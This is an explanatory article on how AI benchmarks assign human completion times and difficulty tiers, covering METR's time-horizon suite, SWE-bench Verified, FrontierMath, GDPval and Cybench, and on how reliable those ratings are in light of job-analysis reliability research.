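# How Reliable Are Human Ratings of Task Difficulty in AI Capability Measurement?

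## What a difficulty rating is and why AI measurement depends on it

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. A score of 60% means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks are. Many benchmarks therefore give each task a difficulty rating, which is a number or label people choose to show how hard the task is, usually as an amount of human working time. Some of the best-known claims about the speed of AI progress depend on these ratings, especially the claims made by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

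SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which an AI model has to fix real bugs in large open-source projects such as django and matplotlib. Its annotators judged how long one of these bugs would take to fix for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and put it in the lowest of four categories, "<15 min fix". Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, later timed someone fixing the same bug, which took 84 minutes.

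The annotators' category is a difficulty tier. The 84 minutes is a timed baseline, and the person who did the work is a baseliner. A third way to rate the same bug is an expert estimate, in which someone who knows the field gives a single figure, say 40 minutes, without a successful timed attempt to rely on. METR uses estimates where it lacks baselines. Kwa and colleagues did so for 21 of their tasks, based on evidence such as how long similar tasks had taken and how long people had needed in looser trial runs.

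Three more bugs from the lowest tier took baseliners 8, 26 and 67 minutes, so only one of the four fell inside the tier. METR needed a single number for the tier in its calculations and chose 3.9 minutes, less than a twentieth of the time the slowest repair took. Four bugs are a tiny sample, and the annotators were not necessarily wrong, because they were estimating times for an engineer who knew the code, and the baseliners were unfamiliar with it.

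### The time horizon

METR measures AI capability by time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, ranging from about a second to about 30 hours. They recorded a human time for each, had each model attempt each task about eight times, and fitted a curve that predicts success from human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. By March 2026 it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally.

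A 12-hour horizon refers to hours of human work, not to how long the model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, warns against confusing the two and adds that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

This makes the human ratings the only source of the unit, since a model's attempts yield only passes and fails. Designers of school and university tests often work out how hard a question is from the test-takers' results, using a family of statistical methods called item response theory. A question that few people answer correctly counts as hard. Kwa and colleagues used a similar statistical model but fixed each task's difficulty in advance, at the human time. Their scale is easy to read because it is in hours, but any error in the human times carries over into the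 results. If every task length in the suite were doubled and every pass and fail stayed the same, every model's horizon would double.

### Job analysis

Work psychologists have relied on people's judgements of tasks for much longer. Job analysis is the systematic description of a job by rating its tasks. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) pooled 299 estimates of how consistent such ratings are, from 46 studies. The raters were people who hold the job, trained analysts who observe and interview them, and "technical experts" such as supervisors and training specialists. They rated specific tasks ("cleans teeth using a water-pick") or general activities ("estimating quantity"), most often on frequency, importance, difficulty or time spent.

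Employers used job analyses to decide whom to hire, how to train them and what to pay. Dierdorff and Wilson cite a 1988 estimate that a large organisation spent between $150,000 and $4 million a year on these analyses. In the United States, the Uniform Guidelines for Employee Selection Procedures of 1978 set legal requirements for their use. Courts had also ruled repeatedly on whether performance appraisals were related to the job, and Dierdorff and Wilson expected job analyses to face the same scrutiny. They add from experience that employers were often very alarmed to learn that people in the same job had described it inconsistently.

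The parallel with AI benchmarks is close but imperfect. A job analyst mostly wants to know which tasks in a job matter more than others, so a scale from 1 to 7 is enough, but a benchmark designer who wants a time horizon needs estimates in minutes that are accurate in absolute terms.

### True length, error and the logarithmic scale

Dierdorff and Wilson worked within the classical theory of measurement, which begins with a simple equation:

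observed rating = true value + error

The true value for a benchmark task is its true length, the typical time a defined group of people would need for it, measured perfectly. The definition has to specify the group. Kwa and colleagues timed two people fixing a small fault in METR's own code, a missing folder that made a plotting step crash. A maintainer of the code took 5 minutes and an outside contractor took 81, and both repairs got full marks. The two times could both be close to error-free, because the same task has a different true length for maintainers than for outsiders.

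An additive error suits a 7-point scale but not completion times, because an error of 30 minutes is small for a ten-hour task but six times the length of a five-minute one. The factor by which people miss stays roughly constant, so METR (2026), in a March note on the assumptions behind its results, modelled each recorded time as the true length multiplied by a random factor. It estimated that 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. For a one-hour task, 80% of baselines would fall between 20 minutes and 3 hours, and 80% of estimates between 15 minutes and 4 hours.

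Taking logarithms turns the multiplication back into addition, so the classical equation applies again:

log(observed time) = log(true length) + error

On this scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty. Someone who takes three times the true length and someone who takes a third of it are equally far off, in opposite directions. The scale is also useful for a suite of tasks that run from one second to 30 hours, because a few very long tasks would outweigh the rest on an ordinary scale.

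The geometric mean is the appropriate average for this scale. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to a time. If one baseliner needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours, a factor of two from each, whereas the ordinary mean is 2.5 hours. For the four bugs in the lowest SWE-bench tier, the geometric mean is 33 minutes and the ordinary mean is 46. METR assigned that tier 3.9 minutes, the geometric mean of 1 and 15. Kwa and colleagues chose this average because baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicted the models' performance better than the ordinary mean did.

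If completion times are log-normal, their geometric mean estimates the median time, which is lower than the ordinary mean because a few very slow attempts pull the ordinary mean up. With the spread METR found among its baseliners, the ordinary mean would be about a third higher than the geometric mean. An employer estimating the wage bill for a task would want the ordinary mean.

### Reliability, agreement, bias and validity

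Reliability is the share of the variance in the observed ratings that comes from true differences between the tasks:

reliability = variance of true values ÷ variance of observed ratings

If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the observed variance is the true variance plus the error variance, and the ratio of true to observed variance runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).

Reliability is a ratio, so it depends on the tasks as well as the raters. If the true lengths in a suite are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 minute to 16 hours, and one baseliner times each task with the scatter METR estimated, reliability is about 0.87. If only the tasks between 4 and 16 hours are kept, it drops to about 0.21, because the true lengths differ much less while the baseliners' errors stay the same size. High reliability across a whole suite is therefore weak evidence about the reliability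 of its longest tasks, where the horizons of the best models now lie.

Nobody can observe true values, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly, from how far different raters' answers move together. Dierdorff and Wilson describe interrater reliability as essentially an index of covariation, which researchers usually calculate as a correlation. If one rater puts four tasks at 10, 30, 60 and 240 minutes, and a second puts them at 20, 60, 120 and 480, they order the tasks identically and their correlation is a perfect 1. Reliability in this sense is complete even though the raters never agree, meaning that they never give the same number. (Some versions of the intraclass correlation, a related measure, do penalise a consistent difference like this one.) The difference may be harmless to a job analyst who wants to rank tasks, but it would double every METR time horizon.

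A reader also cannot tell from the eight numbers which rater is right. If the true lengths are 10, 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the second rater has a bias, meaning a systematic error in one direction, and overestimates by a factor of two. If the true lengths are 40, 120, 240 and 960 minutes, both raters' estimates are too low. Even two raters who agreed perfectly could both be wrong, because people can share a misconception. Adding raters reduces only the random part of the error. Averaging four independent ratings cuts the variance of that part to a quarter but does not reduce a shared bias.

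Validity is a separate matter, and concerns whether a rating measures what its users want to know. Users of AI benchmarks want to know how hard a task is for an AI model, and the time a human needs is a stand-in for that. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose close to steadily elsewhere. Even perfectly measured human times would therefore be an uneven guide to difficulty for AI. For example, moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

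### What the evidence has to settle

ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR's standard analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. How much harm this does depends first on the size of the random error in those times, which makes each model's horizon less certain. An error of a factor of 3 or 4 on a single task is large, but averaging over many tasks removes some of it.

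The direction of the bias also matters, and METR's own documents describe biases in both directions. METR says on its results page that the recorded times probably overstate what an expert needs, because baseliners have much less context, or prior knowledge of the project, than professionals have in their daily work. Kwa and colleagues describe an opposite bias. They count only successful attempts, which favours short times, and more than half of the attempts at the longer tasks often fail.

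The remaining question is whether the random error or the bias grows with task length. A bias that is the same for all tasks multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time, which is the calendar time in which the best models' horizon doubles. If the bias grows with task length, it changes the apparent speed of progress, because it affects recent models, whose horizons lie among the long tasks, more than old ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, which could cause such a bias, but could not test this without more data from METR.

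In its March note, METR found no clear sign that baselines scatter more on some tasks than on others, but it could check only tasks with several successful baselines, and few long tasks have them. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 were 8 hours or longer, and it had measured human times for only 5 of those and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks estimated to take people far longer still, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

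## How benchmarks assign completion times and difficulty tiers

METR gets most of its human times by paying people to do the tasks and timing them. It has to decide, for example, when to start the clock and how to handle failed attempts, and another organisation could reasonably decide differently. Most other benchmarks use cheaper ratings, which are either estimated by people who know the field or taken from competition times.

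### How METR times people

Most of METR's tasks come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One task, which takes people about 9 minutes, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, using conversion rules inferred from examples. The designers wanted the tasks to be realistic rather than as hard as possible, and Kwa and colleagues expect that someone with a few years of professional experience in the right field could solve most of them.

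The baseliners are professionals in these fields whom METR hires as contractors. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They know the field but not the project, so METR advises readers to think of a task's length as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

Baseliners get the same instructions as the AI model, usually between a sentence and a few paragraphs, along with any task code, data or documentation, and they work in the same computing environment. METR records their screens and audio, and staff review the recordings to prevent cheating, including the use of forbidden AI tools. METR asks baseliners to finish as quickly as possible and pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners.

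Completion times include the time people spend reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that this took between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. A "10-minute task" may contain only two and a half minutes of work on the problem. This overhead hardly matters on a task of several hours.

A program decides whether the attempt succeeded. Each task has a scoring function that gives a mark from 0 to 1, and many tasks allow only 0 or 1. For the rest, METR sets a threshold, which the baseliner knows as the target score and which the AI model also has to reach. This is one of the best features of the procedure because, even if a baseline has other flaws, the person and the model did the same task and had to reach the same score.

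METR then discards failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues began with roughly 460 HCAST attempts and kept 286, after removing failures, attempts on tasks outside their suite and attempts with problems such as the use of a forbidden tool. They ignore failures partly because METR would otherwise need far more attempts per task to work out how the chance of success grows with time. They also argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as lacking expertise for that particular task, or giving up early because the payment scheme made it more profitable to move on to a task that suited them better. Discarding failures lowers the recorded task lengths.

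Finally, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in 35, 56 and 90 minutes, and a fourth gives up after three hours, METR records a task length of 56 minutes and ignores the fourth person's time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. But a baseline needs only one success, so some of the "measured" lengths in the suite are the time one person happened to take.

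### When there is no baseline

Some tasks have no successful baseline, perhaps because every baseliner failed, METR never asked anyone to try, or no contractor chose the task. For these tasks, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes after consulting an expert, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

The looser trial runs behind these estimates come from METR's quality checks. Before using a task in the 2025 suite, METR made sure that at least one person had solved it, but many of these solvers were METR staff or did not work under strict baseline conditions. An "estimated" length can therefore be close to a real measurement or a judgement that a task looks about twice as long as a similar one.

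For some tasks, METR has both an estimated and a measured completion time, because a researcher wrote down an estimate before baseliners succeeded. METR could check its estimates only on these tasks, and they scatter somewhat more widely than single baselines do. However, the check covers only tasks that somebody completed under timed conditions, and METR needs estimates mostly for tasks that nobody did.

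### RE-Bench and SWAA

METR's second source of tasks is RE-Bench, a small set of research problems in machine learning. In one, the baseliner gets a language model that has been partly scrambled and has to recover as much of its performance as possible. In another, the baseliner writes code to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. The problems have no natural end, because the score can always go a little higher.

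METR therefore reversed the procedure for RE-Bench, giving people a fixed 8 hours and telling them to get the best score they could. The average score of those who worked for between 7 and 9 hours became the pass mark for AI models. METR set the 8-hour length of every RE-Bench task in advance, so the human data determine only how good a solution has to be.

An HCAST task's length is the typical time of the people who succeeded. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average human score, so a good share of the people who worked the full 8 hours, perhaps around half, would have failed. RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores, making the pass mark harder for models to reach. METR counts these tasks as baselined, which is fair in the sense that people did them under controlled conditions, but nobody measured how long the tasks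 take to complete.

SWAA (software atomic actions) covers the short end of the scale with 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote them because the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, which was too long for measuring models like GPT-2 and GPT-3.

METR's usual set-up adds a delay of seconds to tens of seconds, which is too long to time a two-second task accurately, so it built a separate web app for SWAA. Its own employees were the baseliners. The timer starts after they have read the general instructions and stops when they answer. METR timed each multiple-choice question four times and each fill-in-the-blank question three times. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, but METR had raised this success rate by starting with 71 tasks and dropping the ones that more than one person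 got wrong.

A single time-horizon curve combines times in seconds from METR employees, times in minutes and hours from contractors, and a group of tasks at exactly 8 hours. What counts toward completion time also changes at around one minute, since SWAA leaves out reading the general instructions and HCAST counts all reading. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in the models' success rates there. The timing change may have contributed to it, but the two task sets differ in so many other ways that it would be hard to tell.

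### How many of the lengths METR measured

METR's enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 157 tasks from HCAST, 5 from RE-Bench and 66 from SWAA. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of these 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a baseline. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economics paper about whether AI could accelerate its own development, supports this figure. It aimed to use only measured lengths and found 96 of them in HCAST and RE-Bench together. Adding the SWAA tasks brings the total to 162, which leaves 66 of the 228 tasks, or 29%, with estimates.

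| | 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks with an estimated length | 21 (12%) | 66 (29%) |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with a baseline | 6 | 5 |

The 29% share of tasks with estimated lengths understates how much the suite relies on estimates when measuring recent models. Many of the tasks with measured lengths belong to SWAA, and tasks that take a few seconds make almost no difference to a recent model's horizon. Of the 162 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, 41% have estimated lengths, rising to 84% among those that take 8 hours or more.

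The measured tasks are mostly short. Half of the 96 tasks take less than about 25 minutes, and three quarters take less than 1.3 hours. Only 15 take more than 4 hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours.

METR expanded the suite mainly by adding tasks with estimated rather than measured lengths. Between the two versions, the number of measured lengths outside SWAA rose from 82 to 96, while the number of estimates rose from 21 to 66. METR also changed the human times for 26 existing tasks, in half the cases because the task itself had changed. Task lengths are current best figures, which METR may revise.

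The long tasks lack baselines because timing people on them would take too many hours. In the 2025 work, METR paid baseliners for at most 8 hours on a task, yet baselining still took 2,529 hours in total, or about four and a half hours for each HCAST or RE-Bench attempt. If a task takes 100 hours, half of all attempts fail, and failures take as long as successes, METR would need eight attempts to get four usable times. Those attempts would take 800 hours, nearly a third of the total for the entire 2025 suite.

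The suite that METR released on 20 November 2026 extends further into this range, again with estimated task lengths. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in a single appendix. The new suite also includes open-ended tasks that cannot be scored automatically. Newsroom America reports that in one task the model must design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then score.

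Tasks of this kind are hard to assign a length to because they have no definite end. On HCAST, a baseliner is finished when the scoring function returns a pass. But someone designing an evaluation could stop after a day or keep improving it for a month, so the "completion time" depends on what the researchers would accept. One solution, used in RE-Bench, is to fix the hours and compare the quality of the results. METR did compare quality on another of the new tasks, in which models and people both scored philosophical arguments.

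### Asking people how long the work would take

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known benchmark with time bands. OpenAI made it in 2024 from an older collection of bugs, because many of the originals had vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers and assigned three to each of 1,699 bugs. The developers could see the bug report, the accepted fix and the tests. Their main job was to flag faulty tasks, and estimating how long each fix would take was secondary.

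The developers did not have to fix the bug, only to choose from four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, 1 to 4 hours, and over 4 hours. OpenAI reduced the three answers to a single band but also released the individual answers, so anyone can work out how often the developers agreed. It kept 500 of the bugs for the final benchmark, and about nine in ten of them fall in the two bands below an hour.

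Bands like these are adequate for telling a quick fix from an afternoon's work, but they are awkward for calculating a time horizon, which requires converting each band into a number of minutes. METR assigned 3.9 minutes to the lowest band by assuming that it begins at 1 minute. If METR had started the band at 5 minutes, the same formula would have given 8.7 minutes. Neither starting point comes from the annotators, who said only that the fix would take less than 15 minutes. The highest band is even harder to convert because it has no upper limit.

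FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, combines tiers with estimates in hours. The mathematician who writes a problem also gives it three ratings. The first, from 1 to 5, rates the background knowledge the problem requires, from high school up to research level. The other two estimate how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas and then to work out the answer. At least one other mathematician reviews the problem and its ratings.

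Separating ideas from execution is sensible, because a problem can take a week of thought and then ten minutes of calculation. But the problem's author can't easily judge how long the idea takes to find, because someone who built a problem around a particular trick never had to search for it. A reviewer who has read the solution has a similar handicap, and someone checking an existing rating may also be reluctant to change it much.

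Published FrontierMath results usually refer to tiers rather than these hours. Tiers 1 to 3 run from roughly undergraduate level to early research, and Epoch AI commissioned Tier 4 separately as a harder set. A "Tier 4" label therefore partly reflects what Epoch AI asked the problem's author to write. The tiers roughly order the problems by difficulty, but the labels alone don't show whether the step from Tier 3 to Tier 4 is larger than the step from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

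GDPval, also from OpenAI, goes well beyond software and mathematics, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The person who wrote each task reports how long it takes in real working life. These writers have at least 4 years of experience in the occupation, and 14 on average, and OpenAI screened them with an interview, a background check and a quiz. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, several independent reviewers from the occupation then check the reported time and correct it where they disagree.

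These raters have far more context than METR's baseliners. A task writer with 14 years in a job is thinking of familiar work with familiar tools, and a newcomer might need much longer for the same task. So 4 hours in GDPval and 4 hours in HCAST don't represent the same level of difficulty.

The GDPval times have quartiles of 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the longest is 605 hours. Such round quartiles suggest that people were thinking in half days and full days, as one would expect from self-reports. OpenAI has published summary figures and released 220 of the tasks, but not the times for individual tasks. An outsider could hire people to do the public tasks but couldn't compare their times with the original time for each task.

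### Borrowing times from a competition

Cybench bases its difficulty ratings on competition results, which avoids both the cost of baselines and the guesswork of estimates. Its 40 cybersecurity challenges come from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge's difficulty rating is its first-solve time, the time the fastest team needed to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

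First-solve times show how long skilled, highly motivated people actually took, and the benchmark's designers got them for free. But a first-solve time is the fastest time among all competitors, so it tends to fall as more people compete. If individual times vary as much as METR found among its baseliners, the fastest of 10 competitors would typically need about a third of the median time, and the fastest of 100 about a seventh. The same challenge would therefore look more than twice as easy at the larger event.

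Competitors also work in teams, so an hour on the clock may represent several hours of work. The clock generally starts when the organisers release a challenge, even if every team is busy with something else. A first-solve time of 10 hours could mean that the best team worked on the challenge for 10 hours, or that nobody looked at it for the first 8. First-solve times therefore shouldn't be compared with HCAST baselines without some conversion, which would need data on how many teams tried each challenge and when they began.

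The table below sorts the benchmarks by how they get their ratings. "Measured" means that somebody did the task against a clock.

| Benchmark | Type of rating | Who supplies it | Raters per task | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST, with baseline | Measured | Contractors without context | About 4 attempts, of which 1 or more succeed | Yes, as scatter between baseliners |
| HCAST, without baseline | Estimated | A METR researcher, sometimes with an expert | Usually 1 | Yes, against baselines where both exist |
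| SWAA | Measured | METR employees | 3 or 4 attempts | None known |
| RE-Bench | Fixed at 8 hours, with a measured pass mark | METR, using contractors' scores | Several | Does not apply to the length |
| Cybench | Measured | The fastest team in a competition | 1 | Does not apply |
| GDPval | Estimated | The task's writer, with corrections by reviewers | 1 writer and several reviewers | None known for times |
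| FrontierMath | Categorical, with estimates in hours | The problem's author, with a check by a reviewer | 2 or more | None known for difficulty |
| SWE-bench Verified | Categorical | Python developers | 3 | Individual answers released |

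## How closely raters agree

Most AI benchmarks come with no figures on how closely their difficulty raters agree. Work psychologists have reported such figures for their own ratings since the 1950s, and Dierdorff and Wilson averaged the ones they could find. Their results give a rough idea of how much agreement to expect and show how misleading a reliability figure can be when the reader doesn't know how many raters produced it.

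### What job analysts found

Of the 299 estimates in the meta-analysis, 214 compare different raters. When people rated specific tasks, the average interrater reliability was 0.77. It was 0.63 on scales of difficulty and 0.67 on scales of time spent. Reliability varies widely around these averages. For time-spent ratings, Dierdorff and Wilson estimate that the middle 80% of true reliabilities lie between 0.31 and 1.00. The average for difficulty comes from only ten estimates in three studies.

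The other 85 estimates measure how closely people agree with themselves, usually by having the same person rate the same tasks again, on average six and a half weeks later. The average for difficulty was 0.49. This is lower than the agreement between different raters, probably because 0.49 is an average for individual raters, while many of the figures for agreement between raters describe the pooled rating of a large group. Pooling reduces noise, so a large group's rating can look consistent even when its members' individual ratings are inconsistent.

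The Spearman-Brown formula adjusts for this. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula follows from the definition of reliability as true variance divided by observed variance. Averaging k independent raters leaves the true variance unchanged and divides the error variance by k. If a single rater's reliability is 0.10, averaging raises it to 0.36 with five raters, 0.74 with 25 and 0.92 with 100, although the individual raters are no more reliable. The formula also works in reverse, so if the average of 100 raters has a reliability of 0.92, a single rater's reliability is 0.10.

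Dierdorff and Wilson used the formula to convert every estimate to the same number of raters. They also applied it to the number of questionnaire items, treating a longer questionnaire like a longer test. The table gives their averages for ratings of specific tasks.

| Ratings of tasks | Number of estimates | Uncorrected | 5 raters, 100 items | 25 raters, 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 119 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
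| By job holders | 100 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| By analysts | 10 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| By technical experts | 9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Of importance | 11 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Of frequency | 10 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Of difficulty | 10 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Of time spent | 23 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

With five raters, reliability is only 0.37 for difficulty and 0.23 for time spent. The correction lowers time spent the most, from above difficulty to well below it. The 23 estimates for time spent came from a combined sample of 10,785, or about 470 per estimate, so heavy pooling had raised the uncorrected figure.

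The correction also reverses the ranking of job holders and analysts. Job holders appear to be the most consistent raters before the correction, at 0.77, but after it analysts reach 0.76 and job holders only 0.39. An invented example shows how group size can cause this. Suppose that 50 job holders together reach a reliability of 0.77 and two analysts together reach 0.63. These figures imply a reliability of 0.06 for a single job holder and 0.46 for a single analyst, so five job holders would reach 0.25 and five analysts 0.81. Job holder groups were also larger in the real studies, with about 244 people behind each estimate, compared with 16 for analysts.

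These corrected values are rough. The overall figure of 0.31 is lower than the figure for each of the three rater groups it combines, which is impossible for a weighted average. Either the overall figure was calculated differently or the published table contains a mistake. Dierdorff and Wilson also warn that the formula assumes job holders are interchangeable as raters.

The correction for items is a problem when applying the table to AI benchmarks. In the formula, tripling the number of items has the same effect as tripling the number of raters, so 5 raters with 300 items and 15 raters with 100 items both get 0.57 for difficulty. That makes sense for a total score, because errors on separate items partly cancel in the sum. But METR needs a length for each task, and that estimate would become more accurate only with more raters for that task, not with more tasks in the suite.

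### What carries over to completion times

In job analysis, "time spent" means how much of a person's working time a task takes up, not how long it takes to do once. A receptionist who answers 200 one-minute calls a day would rate "answers the telephone" very high, although each call is short. The low agreement on this scale is therefore weak evidence of how well people can judge that a particular bug takes 40 minutes to fix.

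Difficulty scales are closer to what benchmark designers want, but they often measure something else too. *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity* (Weekley, Labrador and colleagues, 2019) gives "how difficult that task is to learn" as a typical question. A task can be hard to learn but quick to do, such as reading an X-ray, or easy to learn but slow to do, such as checking 5,000 invoices.

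After the correction, people agreed more on importance and difficulty, which are judgements of relative value, than on frequency and time spent, which are judgements about time. Dierdorff and Wilson credit an anonymous reviewer with noticing this pattern. Two people in the same job may really spend different numbers of hours on a task, and that alone could lower agreement on the two scales about time. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that people should rank tasks by difficulty while time is measured with a clock.

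There is better evidence that people agree more about concrete things than about abstract ones. Dierdorff and Morgeson (2009), in *Effects of descriptor specificity and observability on incumbent work analysis ratings*, analyzed how 47,137 job holders in more than 300 occupations rated the importance of tasks, responsibilities, knowledge, skills and personal traits. Ratings of descriptors that were neither specific nor observable, most clearly traits, were less reliable, and more of their variance came from the quirks of individual raters. Dierdorff and Wilson's uncorrected average reliability was also higher for specific tasks (0.77) than for general activities (0.61), although general activities come out slightly ahead with 5 raters and 100 items.

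A benchmark task is about as specific as a rated item can be, and anyone can time how long it takes. This suggests that raters would agree more closely on estimates in minutes or hours than on labels such as "research level", which leave each rater to decide what counts as research. No one has tested this by having the same raters give both kinds of rating on a benchmark, so it remains an extrapolation from importance ratings.

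### How far METR's times scatter

The most direct evidence on completion times comes from METR's data. For tasks that several baseliners had completed, METR treated the geometric mean of their times as the true length. Individual times had a standard deviation of 0.78 around that mean, in natural log units. Expert estimates, compared with later baselines of the same tasks, had a standard deviation of 1.05.

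Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale converts it into a factor. A typical baseline is off by a factor of about 2.2, and a typical estimate by about 2.9. If the errors follow a bell curve, 80% of them fall within 1.28 standard deviations, or a factor of 2.7 for baselines and 3.8 for estimates, which METR rounds to 3 and 4. One baseline in twenty would be off by more than a factor of 4.6, and one estimate in twenty by more than 7.8.

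Two baseliners tend to differ from each other by more than either differs from the task's true length, because both make errors. With METR's standard deviation, half of all pairs would differ by a factor of more than 2.1, and a fifth by more than 4.1. So if one contractor takes an hour on a task, the next could easily take two, and four hours would not be extraordinary.

Averaging reduces error at the rate the Spearman-Brown formula implies. METR assumes that the error variance of a task's estimated length is 0.78² divided by n, where n is the number of successful baselines. With four baselines, the standard deviation is 0.39, and 80% of the averages fall within a factor of 1.65 of the true length. One baseline is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent estimates.

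Both standard deviations could be somewhat wrong. The baselines used to judge the estimates are themselves noisy. If METR made no allowance for this, the 1.05 includes some of the baselines' error, and the estimates are better than they look. For tasks with a single baseline, the true figure would then be about 0.70, which would make an estimate roughly as good as a baseline. The recorded baseline times also probably vary less than the times of everyone who might have tried, because people who would have been very slow often give up and METR discards their attempts.

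METR's calculation also treats every attempt as independent, although contractors choose their tasks and many of them do several. If a fast contractor supplies the only baseline for three related tasks, all three length estimates will be too short. *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* (2008) covers this kind of data, in which the sets of things that raters rate only partly overlap. It shows that the usual reliability coefficients can be wrong for such data and proposes a replacement. METR could use a similar method to separate the effect of a contractor's speed from the effect of a task's difficulty, provided that enough contractors attempt the same tasks.

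### Agreement on time bands

In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers put each SWE-bench bug in one of four time bands. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 bugs carefully themselves. Every developer had to pass a test based on those bugs before starting work and got detailed feedback along the way. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for how far the developers agreed on the time bands.

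The final label also does not show how much the developers disagreed. According to *SWE-smith* (2025), which trained a model to predict these labels, the final band is the one most of the developers chose, or the middle one if all three differed. A bug that all three put below 15 minutes therefore gets the same label as a bug that two put below 15 minutes and the third put at 1 to 4 hours.

In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) did calculate agreement for the other two questions the developers answered. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff recommended treating values below about 0.67 as unreliable, and both questions fell well below that. Alpha was 0.41 for whether the tests were fair. For whether the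 bug report was clear, it was 0.24 in one part of the paper and 0.21 in another.

Oliva and colleagues did no better than the developers when they labelled bugs themselves, which suggests that the developers' disagreements weren't simply due to carelessness. Seven researchers with software experience practised on OpenAI's examples for a week, then labelled 840 new bugs over seven weeks, with two people on each bug and regular meetings to discuss conflicts. The work took about 882 hours. Their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity, and from just below zero to 0.39 for the tests.

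Low agreement on clarity could also affect the time bands. If a report was too ambiguous to solve, OpenAI told developers to imagine that someone had clarified what was needed and estimate the time from there. Developers who disagree about whether a report is clear are therefore estimating the time for different tasks. This matters less for the 500 bugs in the final benchmark, because OpenAI dropped any bug that at least one developer marked as seriously unclear.

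Any agreement figure for the bands would need a large correction for chance, because most bugs fall in two of the four bands. Epoch AI counts 39% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified in the lowest band, 52% in the next, and only three bugs in the band above 4 hours. Two raters who picked bands at random in those proportions would agree 43% of the time.

Even close agreement would not show that the bands are right. Epoch AI found that they track the amount of code in the accepted fix, which OpenAI's developers could see. Fixes for bugs in the lowest band changed an average of only five lines. If the developers all judged by the size of the fix, they would agree closely but would all miss the hour that someone might spend finding which five lines to change. Kwa and colleagues ran a few baselines on bugs from the lowest band, and these took an average of 33 minutes, which fits that pattern.

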